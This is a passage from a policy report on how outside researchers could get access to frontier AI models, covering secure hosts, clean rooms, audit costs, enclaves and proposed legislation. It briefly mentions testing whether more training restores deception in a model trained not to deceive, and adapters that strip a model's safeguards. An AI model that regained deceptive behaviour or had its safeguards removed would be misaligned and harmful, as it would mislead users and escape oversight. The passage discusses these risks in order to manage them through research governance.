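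Suppose a developer says it has trained its current model not to deceive users, and a group wants to test whether a little more training brings the deception back. The test requires the current model rather than an older one, so the work belongs in a FedRAMP High region with dedicated machines or on a separate, well-protected laboratory cluster. The group could train adapters instead of changing all the weights. The host should treat each adapter as sensitive, because one that removes a model's safeguards could be dangerous in the hands of anyone who also had the model.

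Testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon belongs in a classified system, like the NNSA's tests of Claude, because the testers need to know nuclear secrets. If they found a dangerous answer, they could write a harmless question that triggers the same kind of failure and ask a group doing unclassified research to study the cause. They would need a classification review before sharing even the harmless question.

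Matching hosts to risk has a serious drawback. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the deepest access may suit models with large jumps in capability, but these models would be held at the sites where white-box research is slowest and the fewest people can take part. The most secure sites would therefore need the best research tools to keep scientists from learning most about the least important models.

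Someone also has to decide which host gets each model. A developer could exaggerate a model's risk to keep critics away, or play it down to get cheap research from a university. A government could classify a model as dangerous to bring it under its own control. An independent panel could assign risk levels and review them every six months, but it would need information about each model's abilities that the developer might not want to share.

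NDIF, the Los Alamos installation and the NNSA's tests of Claude each resemble part of this system. Nobody set them up as a single program, so there is little evidence about how well projects would move between such hosts.

### Supervised access at the developer's site

Researchers could also visit the developer and work there. The weights would stay where they are, so thieves would have no second copy to steal. The developer's engineers could fix problems, and visitors could study a model still in training. These are large advantages over all three ways of dividing the work.

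Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors that would also work for visiting researchers. Auditors could examine confidential material in a clean room, a physically or digitally isolated space. Companies planning a merger already use clean rooms, along with "clean teams" whose members see the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Developers could also issue monitored laptops and give each auditor only part of the confidential information. Charnock and colleagues add escorts, document rooms and accounts that expire automatically.

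Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a more thorough one lasting several months could cost $1 million or more. These audits would examine a company's practices as well as its models, so a single interpretability study might cost less. A GovCloud deposit costs about $2.8 million a year, so it makes financial sense only if several groups share it or a project needs the model for a long time.

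Developers have limited staff to supervise visitors, and Charnock and colleagues warn that staff experienced with such safeguards may not have time. A deposit moves much of this work to the host. Visitors also have to travel, and a second group that wants to check a finding needs a new invitation.

A more serious problem is that the developer controls everything. It can watch the experiments, give visitors a different version of the model or decline to invite them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, even though the two had previously worked together.

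Confidential computing can solve part of this problem without a deposit. The Gemini pilots ran on Google's machines but kept the evaluators' prompts from Google. An enclave could also give visitors a hash of the weights they are studying, to compare with a hash of the model that customers use. The developer would have to prove that the second hash really came from that model, perhaps by serving customers from an enclave too.

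The developer's site is therefore usually the best choice for a short study that the developer welcomes. Dividing control is more useful for long studies, repeated checks by competing groups and questions that the developer does not want asked. But the developer must first agree to the deposit, and it is most likely to refuse when it expects such questions.

A law could change that. Beers and Toner point to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for AI could require developers to support approved projects but let them choose between depositing their model weights and providing supervised access at their own site.
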